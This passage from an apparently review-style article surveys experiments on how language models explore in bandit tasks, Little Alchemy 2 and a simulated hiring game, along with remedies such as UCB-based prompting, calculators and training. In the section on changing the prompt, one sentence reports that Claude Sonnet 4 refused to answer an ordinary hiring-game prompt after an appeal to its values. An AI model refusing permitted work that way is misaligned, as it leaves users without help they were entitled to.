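A higher score for a button means a higher probability of pressing it. The fraction $n_t/T$ is roughly the share of the game played so far, so evidence matters more as the game goes on. The sampling gain $m$ sets how strongly evidence guides the next press. Inertia, $\gamma$, is a tendency to repeat the last press, and $i_k$ is 1 for the button pressed last and 0 for the others. The full version also penalises choosing hidden buttons.

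| Player | Memory $\beta$ | Sampling gain $m$ | Inertia $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal player | 0.00 | 3.76 | 0.65 |
| People | 0.08 | 1.74 | 0.06 |
| gpt-oss-20b, little reasoning | −2.34 | 2.04 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-20b, extended reasoning | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5, little reasoning | −0.04 | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | −0.01 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, little reasoning | 0.26 | 0.61 | 1.05 |
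| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.25 | 0.96 | 1.11 |

With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gives the second result about a tenth of the weight of the first, and the third less than a hundredth, so the first result dominates the later ones. With extended reasoning, it gives even the fifteenth result about half the weight of the first. People give slightly more weight to later results. By the end of a 15-round game, they give the first result about a third of the weight of the last.

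GPT-5 with little reasoning had a different problem. Its memory was nearly even, but the evidence barely affected which button it pressed. Leaving aside inertia, the tendency to repeat the last press, one green result halfway through a game divides the odds of pressing that button again by about four for people but only 1.1 for GPT-5. Inertia multiplied the odds that GPT-5 would repeat its last press by about four. Extended reasoning removed almost all the inertia, but left the sampling gain at about a third of people's.

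Across the 36 combinations of model and setting, differences in the fitted values accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in sampling loss. Memory contributed most, at 27 percentage points, compared with 8 for sampling gain. This is a correlation between models, so something else about the weaker models could cause both the uneven memory and the poor sampling. The researchers also changed one value at a time in a simulated optimal player. Uneven memory raised its sampling loss by 3 to 4 points and its inference loss by 17 to 21, though this doesn't show that the language models have uneven memory.

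The fitted values need careful interpretation. Inertia must partly reflect something other than a habit of repeating choices, because the formula gives the optimal player, which has no such habit, more inertia than it gives people. The values can also compensate for each other. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b had a high sampling gain, but this does not mean that it used evidence well, since its memory contained little beyond the first result.

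Whether a model favours early or recent results may also depend on the task. GPT-4o mini favours early results in the button game, but in the repeated gambles that Horowitz and Plonsky studied, it in many cases followed the most recent outcome almost every time.

Guiomar and colleagues then examined the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b as it played 50 games at each of two reasoning levels. They trained probes, simple formulas that predict the model's choice from that activity. The probes predicted choices well at the level they were trained on ($R^2$ above 0.8) but failed at the other.

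The researchers used the game described earlier, in which button C shows red twice at the start and button A later becomes the better answer. They averaged the model's internal activity for each choice, then checked which average the model's activity was closest to in every round. With extended reasoning, the activity moved away from C's average in round 12, passed close to B's and stayed near A's from round 14. With little reasoning, it remained closest to C's average throughout.

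The internal activity changed much as the fitted memory predicted. But this detailed comparison covers only one game, and the researchers did not alter the activity to see whether the choices would change. They also measured the activity over the last five tokens of the model's working, when the model had often already named its choice. The activity may therefore reflect the decision rather than its cause. Showing a model the same results in a different order would test more directly whether early evidence holds it back.

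### Choosing before weighing what an option could lead to

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, propose that models settle on a choice before they have processed what it might lead to. If so, more processing before each choice should improve exploration.

One test used the video game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover new ones, such as steam from water and fire. At first every combination works, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible in the full game do, or about 1.3 per cent. As their collection grows, players have to choose combinations more carefully.

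An element may be worth trying because the player has seldom used it and so is uncertain what it can make. Pan and colleagues measured this uncertainty as $\sqrt{\log T/(t_e+1)}$, where $T$ is the number of trials and $t_e$ is the number of times the player has used element $e$. This measure resembles the exploration bonus in the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. An element may also be worth having because it leads to many others, a property they call empowerment. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one.

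People discovered an average of 42 elements within 500 trials. In 500 trials, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 9, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 25, GPT-4o averaged 35 and o1 averaged 177. DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers tested briefly, came close to the human level.

The human average understates how well people did. The 29,493 players made about 4.7 million trials, an average of 159 each, and 90 per cent stopped before 500. People therefore found more elements than GPT-4o in far fewer attempts, and part of o1's lead comes from playing longer. The game is also public, so o1's training data may have included some of the combinations.

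Pan and colleagues then estimated how much uncertainty and empowerment (where a choice might lead) influenced each player's choices. The main models, except o1, favoured little-used elements but gave almost no weight to empowerment. Raising the temperature strengthened the preference for little-used elements but did not reliably affect the use of empowerment.

To find out why, Pan and colleagues examined the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the 80 processing steps that text passes through. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a layer's activity into separate features, to look for the features that best matched uncertainty and empowerment. The best match for uncertainty was in layer 2 (a correlation of 0.73), and the best match for empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55). The feature that best predicted the model's choice was in layer 1. They infer that the model may have decided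 before it processed empowerment, which is what they mean by thinking too fast.

The order of the layers is only correlational evidence. By layer 1, the model has had little opportunity to combine an element with the rest of the prompt, so the feature there may mark elements that the model tends to pick rather than a decision it has already made.

When Pan and colleagues switched off the empowerment feature, the model gave empowerment even less weight, so this feature does influence its choices. But that result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model's choice is already settled by layer 2, because switching off a feature in layer 72 would then come too late to matter. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's answers invalid, which reveals little about exploration. Strengthening the features did not improve play, and Pan and colleagues say the underlying cause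 remains unclear.

The prediction that more thinking helps has mixed support. The success of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 fits it, but they differ from GPT-4o in their training as well as in how long they reason. When Pan and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, reflect and avoid repeating itself, it averaged 43 elements, which was not reliably better than without those instructions (p = 0.30).

Comparisons of the same model with more and less reasoning are more informative, but their results also conflict. Switching on extended reasoning brought Gemini 2.5 Flash's exploration close to people's in a stable bandit task. In the button game, extended reasoning improved models' final answers much more than their choice of what to press. GPT-5-mini did worse with more reasoning in two of the harder search tasks.

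### Training that rewards the likely or immediately correct answer

Exploration often means choosing an option that is probably worse in the short term, so training that rewards likely or correct answers might discourage it. The clearest test is to compare the same model before and after that training.

Chen and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen 2.5 7B on five-armed bandit games. One version learned from worked examples of UCB, another from the rewards it earned in the game, and a third from a reward for making the same choice as UCB. All played 64 test games of 300 rounds. The table gives average reward per round.

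| Player | Greedy choices, first 50 rounds | Games without the best arm from round 150 | Average reward, all 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before bandit training | 49% | 0% | 0.79 |
| Trained on worked examples | 84% | 6% | 1.05 |
| Trained on game rewards | 78% | 5% | 1.01 |
| Trained to match UCB's choices | 85% | 9% | 1.05 |
| UCB | 83% | 5% | 1.04 |
| Thompson sampling | 67% | 0% | 1.00 |
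| Greedy rule | 90% | 25% | 1.01 |

Training made Qwen greedier and caused some suffix failures, but it also made Qwen much better at the game. Before training, Qwen had never abandoned the best arm, partly because it chose so erratically. The differences in suffix failures are small, since 9 per cent is six games and UCB's 5 per cent is three.

The version trained to match UCB shows how greed can develop even when the teacher explores. Its written working usually contained a formula close to UCB's, but with one important change:

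$$\text{UCB: } Q + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}} \qquad\quad \text{Learned: } Q + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{N}}$$

$Q$ is an arm's average reward, $N$ is how often the player has tried it and $t$ is the number of rounds so far. UCB's bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing with $t$, so the player eventually returns to it, whereas the learned formula's bonus changes only when the player tries that arm. With the researchers' value of $C = 0.5$, an arm tried once has a UCB bonus of 0.76 in round 10 and 1.19 in round 300. Under the learned formula, its bonus stays at 0.42 unless the player tries it again.

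Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because exploratory choices were rare in training. Training games lasted 50 rounds, and about 83 per cent of UCB's choices in the first 50 rounds were greedy. A student that learned only to pick the leading arm would earn most of the reward for copying UCB. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by training another model with more exploratory examples.

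Training with rewards does not always reduce exploration. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model on game rewards, and its coverage fell at first but ended 12 percentage points higher than before training. Training moved Gemma and Qwen in different directions, possibly because Gemma initially stuck to a few buttons while Qwen chose erratically.

There is less direct evidence about training outside bandit games. In *Look Before You Leap*, Qwen3-4B discovered less of the text-based worlds after it was trained to complete tasks, which supports the idea that rewarding completion can discourage exploration. The broader claim that ordinary training narrows a model's answers, and so makes it explore too little, is still a conjecture.

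Comparing models with different training doesn't settle the question either. Among 19 open models in the button game, Guiomar and colleagues found that the type of training accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in success and model size for 9 per cent. But they limited the models in the basic group to a one-token answer and let the others write out their working, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of writing out the working.

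### Following the stated goal

A model may explore little because it is told only to get good results. If so, it has understood the task and made a reasonable choice, and it should explore more when told to or when it has more rounds left to use what it learns.

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared a prompt that only stated the objective with one that told the model to explore. Given only the objective, models often committed early to a worse arm, which suggests that they did not infer that exploring would help. Even with instructions to explore, they had trouble when the arms had nearly equal success rates.

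In the first table, adding a hint to the list of rounds made GPT-3.5 pick the least-tried button more often, but it did not explore sensibly, because it then picked the leading button only about as often as chance would predict. In GPT-4's full games, the hint alone did not prevent suffix failures.

Greedy choice can also be a good way to pursue the stated goal. In Chen and colleagues' games, the greedy rule gave up on the best arm a quarter of the time, yet its average reward was as high as Thompson sampling's. The arms' average rewards varied from game to game, and the second-best arm was often nearly as good as the best. Occasionally getting stuck on a worse arm may be acceptable to a user who cares only about the average result, but perhaps not to one who needs a reliable result every time.

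But this defence does not cover most of the failures. Earning as much as possible over 100 rounds usually requires some exploration, whether or not the prompt mentions it. A model that accounted for this would explore more when more choices remain, as people do in the horizon task, but the eight models that Hou tested hardly changed how much they explored. In Little Alchemy 2, discovering new elements is the whole goal, and pressing a button in the four-button game carries no penalty. Models chose poorly what to try in both games, so following the stated goal can't be the reason.

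### Effort and the cost of time

People may stop looking because they get bored or want to do something else, but these reasons do not clearly apply to models. In the face experiments, stopping where people did would have been reasonable if each look had some downside. Most players of Little Alchemy 2 stopped long before 500 trials, while the models completed 500 because the researchers had set that number.

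A model's reasoning uses computing time, but the user or developer pays for it, and the model has no other use for the time it saves. A lack of effort also doesn't explain the poor sampling in the button game. With extended reasoning, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each press and 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer, yet extended reasoning improved the final answers more than the sampling.

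Limits on response length can act like time pressure. Schmied and colleagues told Gemma to keep its thinking short and normally allowed it 256 tokens. When they doubled the limit during training, the smallest model did about as well as the trained 9-billion-parameter model. But the researchers set that limit, whereas a person decides when looking further is no longer worth the effort. Developers might also teach a model to stop early by rewarding short answers, though none of these experiments tested that.

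Effort may not fully explain why people stop exploring either, because participants in the face experiments still held false beliefs even when they earned more for accurate estimates.

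## What makes models explore more, and at what cost

If a model explores too little because it has trouble with the calculations, software can do them for it. If it is only following the stated goal, changing the goal should be enough. The easiest remedy is to change the prompt, and the hiring game provides the widest set of tests of this.

### Changing the prompt

Raising the temperature did little. Wu and colleagues had four leading models play 30 games each at a temperature of 1.5 with direct prompting. Only Qwen 2.5 72B sorted the groups significantly less (p = 0.04), and its stratification index of 0.91 was still above people's 0.84. One significant result among four tests is weak evidence that temperature helps. With chain-of-thought prompting, even a temperature of 1.2 made every model tested start writing gibberish after seven to ten rounds. At the default temperature, chain-of-thought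 lowered the index for most of the leading models, but often by too little to rule out chance.

The researchers then tried three appeals to values. One added the sentence "Try to be fair in your decisions." Another told the model it was an assistant that values equality and fairness, and a third described Toma City as a place with a shared norm of valuing diversity. The appeals sometimes reduced sorting, but the effect varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer after the message about its own values.

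A fourth change worked much better. The mayor now paid a bonus for variety on top of the point for a good hire:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{1}{1+n_{g,j}}$$

Here $n_{g,j}$ is the number of people from group $g$ whom the model has already hired in job class $j$. The first Tufa hired in a class earns an extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. The model received only a message that the bonus shrinks with each hire from a group it has already hired for that job, not the formula. Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to sort the groups, but almost every other combination of model and prompt scored below random assignment. These models also sorted less than people who were offered the same bonus.

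The scoring helps explain the difference. With ten vacancies in a class, a player who gives them all to one group earns 2.9 bonus points, while a player who splits them 3, 3, 2 and 2 earns 6.7. Over the whole game, splitting the vacancies this way adds about 15 points. Both players can expect the same 36 points from good hires because the groups are equal.

An appeal to fairness doesn't change the points a model can earn. It also doesn't define fairness, and a model that always hires from the group with the best record may already be fair in one ordinary sense, since it judges by results. Wu and colleagues conclude that models respond far better to a value when it comes as a concrete, measurable incentive. But the bonus they tested was both more precise than the appeals and part of what the model had to maximise. Testing a precise instruction with no bonus, such as "hire each group equally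 often for each class of job", would show which difference matters more.

The low scores suggest that the models were following a new objective rather than exploring. To score below the 0.25 that random hiring scores, a model has to actively balance its hires. A group whose ten jobs split 3, 3, 2 and 2 contributes only 0.03. A model could produce such a split by rotating through the four names in each class without looking at how anyone performed.

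Like the bonus in UCB, this one shrinks as trials accumulate. But in UCB the bonus only affects which option is tried next, and the goal is still to maximise the original reward. In the hiring game, variety became part of the reward. The more varied hiring record would still be better evidence about the groups, as it was for the people in Toma City who met every group equally often. Wu and colleagues measured only whom the models hired under the bonus, not whether their beliefs improved.

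### Giving the model more details

Wu and colleagues used their refugee version to test what happens when a model knows more about a candidate than just their ethnic group. The refugees came from four small ethnic groups, the Taz, Udi, Ket and Tofa, and each refugee was given characteristics chosen at random, regardless of ethnic group.

| Details given about each candidate | Average fall in the stratification index |
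|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

The average was 1.13 without any details and about 0.43 when the model knew both age and education. Most models came close to random assignment, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at around 0.6. Extra details did not always help with Claude, which had sorted less than the others to begin with.

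Wu and colleagues infer that models respond to how relevant a detail is. The averages support this, since age and education together had a much larger effect than hair and tattoos together. But tattoo shape alone reduced the index as much as age did, so relevance can't be the only explanation.

A model with a lower index may still be overgeneralising. Suppose it generalises from two early successes that college graduates do well in Toronto and Ottawa. Graduates are equally common in all four ethnic groups, so sending them to those cities would spread the groups out and lower the index, even though the model had still generalised about a whole category from two cases, this time about education. To check for this, the researchers would need to calculate the same index for age and education.

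For someone worried about ethnic discrimination, the change is an improvement either way. It also suggests that the hiring game, which gives no information about candidates except their group, may overstate how much models would sort by group if they saw full applications. But details such as education are often related to ethnic group in real life, so a model that sorted by education would indirectly sort by group.

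### Letting an algorithm choose

Software outside the model can also decide what to try. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) reviews more than 100 papers, including some on systems in which a bandit algorithm picks the model, prompt or tool for each request.

Choi and colleagues used this approach to stop models from consulting the same peer over and over. Their system uses LinUCB, a version of UCB that predicts rewards from a description of each option. Before each choice, software describes every peer with nine numbers, $x_a$. Three measure how much the peer's latest answer differs from the agent's own, and three measure how much it stands out from everyone's answers. The others are the peer's average past reward, the stage of the discussion and a constant. The software then scores each peer $a$ and picks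 the highest:

$$\text{score}_a = \hat\theta_a^{\top} x_a + \alpha\sqrt{x_a^{\top} A_a^{-1} x_a}, \qquad \hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$$

The first term is the predicted reward, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by $\alpha$. The matrix $A_a$ records which descriptions the agent has seen when choosing this peer, and $b_a$ records the rewards that followed. The bonus is therefore large when a peer is new or when a familiar peer gives an unfamiliar kind of answer.

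After the agent reads the chosen peer's answer and revises its own, the software calculates a reward $r$ and updates the record for that peer only:

$$A_a \leftarrow A_a + x_a x_a^{\top}, \qquad b_a \leftarrow b_a + r\,x_a$$

The reward is the average of the agent's new score and its improvement. On a question marked right or wrong, the agent gets 1 for changing a wrong answer to a right one, 0.5 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong, and −0.5 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

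In a simple case, the description contains only the constant, 1, and $\alpha$ is also 1. $A$ starts at 1 and $b$ at 0, so an untried peer scores 0 + 1 = 1. If the agent tries one peer and earns 1, that peer's $A$ becomes 2 and its $b$ becomes 1. Its score rises to 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21, so the agent chooses it again. If the next reward is 0, the score falls to 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91, and the agent moves on to an untried peer.

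Choi and colleagues tested the system on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages, using the ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B described earlier. The copies discussed each question for five rounds. The algorithm learned during the first 300 questions, and the researchers then froze what it had learned for the other 300. These are the average percentages of exactly right answers:

| How each copy chose a peer | First 300 questions | Second 300 questions |
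|---|---|---|
| No discussion yet | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| LinUCB | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| At random | 27.3 | 23.8 |
| Always the same neighbour | 27.0 | 24.7 |
| Model chose, with a prompt to explore | 22.6 | 24.3 |

When asked to balance exploration and exploitation, the models got worse results than random choice of peers in the first half and about the same results in the second. They had the same descriptions of the peers as LinUCB did, so a lack of information doesn't explain the poor early results.

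LinUCB beat random choice by 4 points while it was learning and by 3 afterwards. It kept its lead after the researchers switched exploration off, so part of the benefit came from using the evidence well rather than from exploring. The useful passages kept moving from copy to copy, so no peer was better than the others for long, and the algorithm mainly had to learn what kind of answer was worth reading. The method also needs the right answers while it learns, which many real tasks don't provide.

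Choi and colleagues show that LinUCB's expected regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log T$ if rewards follow a linear formula, but the proof also needs a bonus that is larger for longer games. In the simplified example, a peer that fails once scores 0.71 until the agent tries it again. If another peer succeeds 80 per cent of the time, its score is likely to stay above 0.71, and with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 the agent may never return to the first peer. A small fixed bonus can therefore still allow the hot stove effect.

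### Giving the model the algorithm's scores

Developers can also give the model the algorithm's calculations and let it make the final choice. *EVOLvE* (2024) does this with UCB, partly because UCB separates an option's estimated reward from its exploration bonus, which makes the reasons for a choice easy to present.

Choi and colleagues tested how much of the calculation software has to do for the model. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-7B had ended up with the worse of two peers in half its games. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt cut this to 23 per cent and reduced regret by about a third. When a calculator worked out the UCB scores, the model never ended up with the worse peer, and its regret almost exactly matched UCB's.

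Calculation was apparently the main obstacle for this model. Calculated scores may help less with a model like Gemma, which often didn't act on its own working. And if a model simply picks the highest score it receives, the developer might as well use the algorithm alone. A model is more useful when it has information that the algorithm lacks, as when suggesting films for UCB to test.

### Training models to explore

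Training can build a strategy into a model, so it doesn't need a calculator when making choices. *EVOLvE* does this by algorithm distillation, which trains a model on records of a good algorithm's choices, in this case UCB's. The records covered both ordinary bandit tasks and tasks where the best option depends on the situation. Small models trained this way could outperform larger ones, so good exploration takes less compute.

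A model that copies a good algorithm's choices may not learn the reasoning behind them. In *When Greedy Wins*, two versions of Qwen trained on UCB seemed to have learned it successfully when they played games similar to their training games, even though one had trouble with negative rewards and the other used a faulty formula.

Another approach is to reward exploration during training. Schmied and colleagues gave the smallest Gemma model an extra point whenever it chose a button it had not tried before. The model then tried more of the buttons, and its regret was lower than after training on the game's rewards alone. This bonus works much like the mayor's, but it ends with the training, so the model is no longer rewarded for choosing a bad option for the sake of variety when it is later put to use.

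How well a learned strategy works on unfamiliar tasks matters more than its score on the training games. Choi and colleagues tested their peer-selection rule, which learns outside the model's weights, by freezing it after training on HotpotQA and applying it to 300 harder questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, with no feedback on which answers were right. After five rounds of discussion, 18.2 per cent of answers were right, compared with 15.7 per cent when each copy of the model always consulted the same neighbour. Models that chose their own peers reached 12.3 per cent, even though they received feedback on whether their answers were right.

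That is encouraging, but the new task still closely resembled the old one, with ten copies of the same model and one passage each. The result doesn't show that the rule would help an agent choose between job candidates or laboratory experiments. Negative rewards were also a small change, and they were enough to disrupt the trained Qwen. Neither result shows whether training can produce a general habit of exploring.

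### What exploration costs

A bonus for variety is harmless only when the groups are equal. Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which each group really was suited to one class of job, and the bonus lowered the success rate because it penalised the right choices.

The size of the loss depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose the right group for each class succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent. Even a player who knew these rates would earn the most in total by giving one vacancy in each class to each of the three unsuitable groups, which means 26.4 good hires on average instead of 36. With rates of 90, 85, 80 and 75 per cent, the most profitable split is 3, 3, 2 and 2, which gives 33.4 good hires. Random hiring would give 33, so almost all the benefit of knowing the groups' abilities would disappear.

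A player who did not know the rates would have to make some of those poor hires to learn them, so only the ones made after the answer is clear are wasted. Wu and colleagues think the main problem is knowing when to use the bonus, because an employer seldom knows beforehand whether the groups differ. A rule such as UCB suits that situation better, because it tries an option less and less often if the option keeps doing badly.

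Forced trials lose some successes even when they find the better option. Suppose a manager is choosing between two groups whose hires succeed 60 and 40 per cent of the time. She hires a fixed number from each, then fills the remaining vacancies from the group with the better record. The table shows how many fewer good hires she makes, on average, than if she had always chosen the better group.

| Forced hires from each group | Good hires lost out of 100 vacancies | Good hires lost out of 1,000 vacancies |
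|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 53.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 38.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 23.6 |

With 100 vacancies, going from 10 to 20 forced hires loses slightly more good hires than it gains. With 1,000, it saves about 15 good hires. With 20 vacancies, she would do better with five forced hires from each group than with ten. Any fixed amount of exploration will therefore be too much for some tasks and too little for others, which is also why UCB did worse than Gemma in a short game with 20 buttons.

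These totals don't show who is harmed by exploration. Testing a bad button only lowers the model's score, but a refugee sent to a city as a test has to live with the result if the placement is poor, while people who arrive later benefit from what the model learned. A developer might accept a good deal of exploration in recommending films and very little in assigning people to places they can't easily leave.

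### Compared with what helps people

Measures that help people out of learning traps also tend to change the evidence they receive. In the bee task, few people fell into the trap when they saw the outcome for every bee, including those they avoided. Appeals seem less effective for people, as they are for models. A warning about small samples did not keep students from stopping early in the first face experiment.

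Changing how learners divide their attention may also help. In *Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2024) had 75 people play a version of the bee game in which two of three features mattered. In the final test, 48 per cent used the full rule and 21 per cent used a one-feature rule. The researchers fitted a learning model to each person's choices to estimate how they had divided their attention. People who concentrated on one of the two important features early on were more likely to end up in the trap.

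This resembles the refugee experiment, where models relied less on ethnic group when they had other details to consider. But Liu and colleagues inferred attention from the same choices that showed which rule a person was using, so the method itself produces some of the relationship. They also did not try to broaden anyone's attention, and in a 2025 experiment, first showing people every kind of safe bee did not prevent the trap.

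Showing the outcomes of options not taken has stronger support, and it would remove a model's need to explore. It works in a game because the program determines what every bee would have done. An employer can sometimes track how rejected applicants do in other jobs, but it rarely learns how they would have performed in the job they applied for.
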